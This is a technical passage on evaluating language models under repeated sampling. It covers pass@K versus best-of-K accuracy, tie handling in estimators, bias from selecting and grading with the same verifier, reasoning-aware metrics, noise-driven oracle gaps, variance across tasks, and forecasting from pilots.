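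Reporting a result at a single value of K can hide a trade-off. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) studies models trained on automatic verdicts on their own answers. This training can raise single-sample accuracy while lowering coverage at large K. Zhou attributes the lower coverage to how rarely the model produces correct answers to hard tasks during training. If a task has a solve rate of 1% and the model trains on groups of eight answers, 92% of the groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other tasks makes the model's answers less varied. Zhou therefore recommends reporting the whole curve, with K = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

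### Estimating best-of-K accuracy

When a selector submits the top-scored candidate, the order of the scores matters as well as the number of correct candidates. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, rank all n candidates from the highest score to the lowest and calculate

best-of-K estimate = Σ α_r · C(n − r, K − 1) / C(n, K),

where r is the rank and α_r is 1 if that candidate is correct and 0 if not. The candidate with rank r is the selector's choice whenever the other K − 1 candidates in the set all rank below it. For six candidates and K = 3, there are 20 possible sets.

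| Rank by score | Correct | Sets in which it is the top candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 10 |
| 2 | no | 6 |
| 3 | no | 3 |
| 4 | no | 1 |
| 5 | yes | 0 |
| 6 | no | 0 |

Best-of-3 accuracy is 10/20, or 0.50. The same six candidates give a single-sample accuracy of 0.33 and a coverage of 0.80 at K = 3, so the selector recovers 36% of the oracle gap.

The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, but a pass-or-fail test suite gives many candidates the same score. If the selector breaks ties at random, replacing each tied candidate's α with the average α of its tied group gives the right result. If the system abstains when nothing passes, every rejected candidate gets an α of zero.

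Hosseini and colleagues estimated best-of-64 accuracy from 128 candidates per problem, using a formula that averages over all possible sets of 64. This avoids repeatedly generating 64 new candidates, but the estimate for a single problem is still noisy because it depends mostly on a few candidates. The top-ranked candidate is selected in half of the sets, and one of the top five is selected in 97%. The formula doesn't work for majority voting, where the winner depends on the whole set, but a team can instead draw random sets from the stored answers and average the results.

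### Selecting and grading with the same tests

Suppose a team uses the verifier from the earlier examples (τ = 0.9, f = 0.05) both to select answers and to grade them. Every submitted answer has already passed the verifier, so the team counts them all as correct. With p = 0.1 and K = 20, it would report 94.5% accuracy when true accuracy is 63.0%. With K = 100, reported accuracy would approach 100%, while true accuracy would level off at 66.7%.

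Iyengar used different tests to select programs and to grade them. On CodeContests, he selected programs with the public tests and graded them with the full set, which meant running 80,403 programs. On HumanEval, he graded with the extended tests, as Stroebl and colleagues did. A separate grader helps only if it catches errors that the selector misses. If two test suites both omit negative numbers, selecting with one and grading with the other would overstate accuracy almost as much as using one suite for both.

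### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

A grader that compares only final answers also counts lucky guesses as correct. The answers in AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a candidate only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on automatic verdicts. Under ordinary pass@K, the original model caught up with and even overtook the trained one as K grew. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Some of the coverage that models seem to lose in training may therefore be lucky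 guesses. The trained model's lead was smaller on MATH-500, where the original model could solve most problems properly given enough attempts.

CoT-Pass@K, the stricter measure, needs a judge to assess the reasoning, and that judge can be wrong too. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each chain of thought several times, and they read cases where pass@K was slightly above zero but CoT-Pass@K was zero. Reading those cases can reveal sound reasoning that the judge rejected, but not unsound reasoning that it accepted. When K is 1,024, a single false acceptance among the samples is enough to mark a problem as solved.

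Wen and colleagues consider ordinary pass@K reliable for programs, because a guess seldom produces code that runs correctly. Reasoning also matters less when the goal is the result itself, such as a working exploit, but it matters a great deal when a reader wants a proof.

### Accuracy from candidates that were not a random sample

Experts often read only the candidates that pass a filter. In the earlier filtering example, where the solve rate is 0.1, the filter passes 180 of 1,000 candidates, and half of those are correct. This 50% is the filter's precision, not the model's accuracy, which is 10%.

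The remedy is to check some rejected candidates as well and weight the results. If experts check half of the 180 passed candidates and a tenth of the 820 rejected ones, each correct candidate they find counts as two if it passed and ten if it was rejected. They would typically find 45 correct candidates among the passed and 1 among the rejected, giving an estimate of 45 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 100 correct candidates out of 1,000.

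Stopping at the first correct candidate can bias the estimated solve rate upward. If every task has a solve rate of 0.1 and checking always continues until a success, the per-task share of checked candidates that are correct averages 0.256, because a task solved on the first check counts as 100%. Dividing total successes by total checks removes this bias when all tasks have the same solve rate. If tasks differ in difficulty, that ratio gives too much weight to the hard tasks, which use most of the checks.

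### Oracle gaps that come from noise

Sometimes the oracle chooses among models instead of individual answers. A team measures several models on each task, picks the highest scorer for each, and treats the improvement as what a perfect router could achieve. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so this improvement can appear even when the models are equally good.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured this effect in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained five versions of a Qwen vision-language model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and drew 16 responses from each version to each of 240 test problems. They counted a problem as covered by a version if at least 10% of that version's responses were correct, which requires two successes out of 16. This differs from the meaning of coverage in pass@K.

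Suppose all five versions have a true success rate of 5% on some problem. None of them covers it, but each has a 19% chance of getting two successes, and there is a 65% chance that at least one version does.

In an experiment by Cakiroglu and colleagues, choosing the best version for each problem appeared to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than using the best single version throughout. They then shuffled the 80 outcomes for each problem among the five versions, which removes any real differences between the versions, and still measured an average gap of 9.6 points. When they chose the versions using eight responses and scored them on the other eight, the gap was 2.0 points. With 64 new responses per version, the originally measured gap fell from 11.3 to 5.8 points, and shuffling reproduced 4.7 of those points.

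A small real advantage is still possible, because the shuffling test detected a true gap of about five points only half the time in simulations with 16 responses.

Ordinary coverage does not have this bias, because it counts correct candidates that the model produced. The bias arises whenever a team picks the best of several measured rates, including when it picks the best selector, threshold or K. Using separate data for choosing and scoring avoids it. Zhou took the same precaution when sorting problems by difficulty. If Zhou had used the same 256 answers to identify hard but solvable problems and to measure coverage on them, coverage could have been 100% by construction.

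### Why more samples per task add little to an average

Drawing more samples shows more precisely how hard each task is, but not whether the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy or hard tasks. For M tasks with n samples each, the variance of the benchmark average is

s(1 − s)/M · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where s is the average solve rate and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. As n grows, the second term vanishes but ρ remains. The effective number of samples per task is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the formula used earlier for panels of judges, and it can never exceed 1/ρ.

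Bay and Yearick measured correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama models on GSM8K and MATH. At these correlations, 10,000 samples of one problem provide only as much information about average accuracy as 1.6 to 2.5 independent samples. The next table applies the formula to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, with s = 0.27 and ρ = 0.48.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Total samples | 95% margin of error |
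|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 128 | ±7.7 points |
| 128 | 2 | 256 | ±6.6 points |
| 128 | 10 | 1,280 | ±5.6 points |
| 128 | 10,000 | 1,280,000 | ±5.3 points |
| 1,280 | 1 | 1,280 | ±2.4 points |

Testing on ten times as many tasks reduces the margin of error far more than drawing 10,000 times as many samples per task. Bay and Yearick recommend drawing about 1/ρ samples per task, which is two here, and using the rest of the budget for new tasks.

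A team can estimate ρ from any log with at least two samples per task. Let B be n times the variance of the observed solve rates across tasks, and let W be the average of n·p(1 − p)/(n − 1), using each task's observed solve rate as p. Then

ρ ≈ (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W).

The limit of 1/ρ applies when the tasks are treated as drawn from a larger population. If the question is only which of two models does better on these 128 problems, extra samples per task keep reducing the error. In either case, estimating coverage at K = 100 requires at least 100 samples per task.

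### Forecasting from a small pilot

Measuring accuracy at K = 10,000 takes a lot of compute, so a team may want to forecast it from a pilot of a few dozen candidates per task. The table gives all of Iyengar's comparisons between the success formula and a power law. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over all values of K beyond the pilot.

| Quantity | Largest K | Iyengar's method | Power law |
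|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Coverage, pool of 175 software agents | 167 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Accuracy, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy, CodeContests public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy, HumanEval tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy, software repair with a score threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Accuracy, software repair with the top-scored patch | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

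Iyengar's method does best when false acceptances make accuracy level off, because a power law fitted to the early results keeps predicting growth. The power law did slightly better for the pool of agents, but the difference is not statistically significant. Fitting a power law to coverage and treating the result as accuracy was the worst approach, with errors of 6 to 24 points for real verifiers.

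A pilot run on an older model is a poor basis for forecasting the coverage of a newer one. Iyengar treated each of the 175 agent systems as one attempt at the SWE-bench Verified issues. When a small pilot contained only the oldest systems, every method predicted far too little coverage, because later systems were much stronger.

Evidence on repeated attempts by the same agent stops at K = 16. Extending it to 64 attempts per issue would take about 32,000 agent runs. Even an accurate forecast up to K = 64 would not establish what happens at much larger K, because early gains do not determine the limit.

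### What a report should state

- Single-sample accuracy, coverage and accuracy with the selector, from the same candidates and at several values of K.
- The number of tasks, the number of candidates per task and the estimator, including its treatment of ties and abstentions.
- The selector's exact rule, and which tasks the team used to choose its settings.
- The information available to the selector and to the grader, and any overlap between them.
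- Whether "correct" refers to the final answer alone or also to the reasoning.
- Which candidates the grader examined, and how the team picked them.
- Precision, the verifier's true and false acceptance rates, and the cost of checking as well as generating.
- A margin of error that reflects the choice of tasks, not only the number of samples.
- For a forecast, the size of the pilot and the largest K that the team actually measured.
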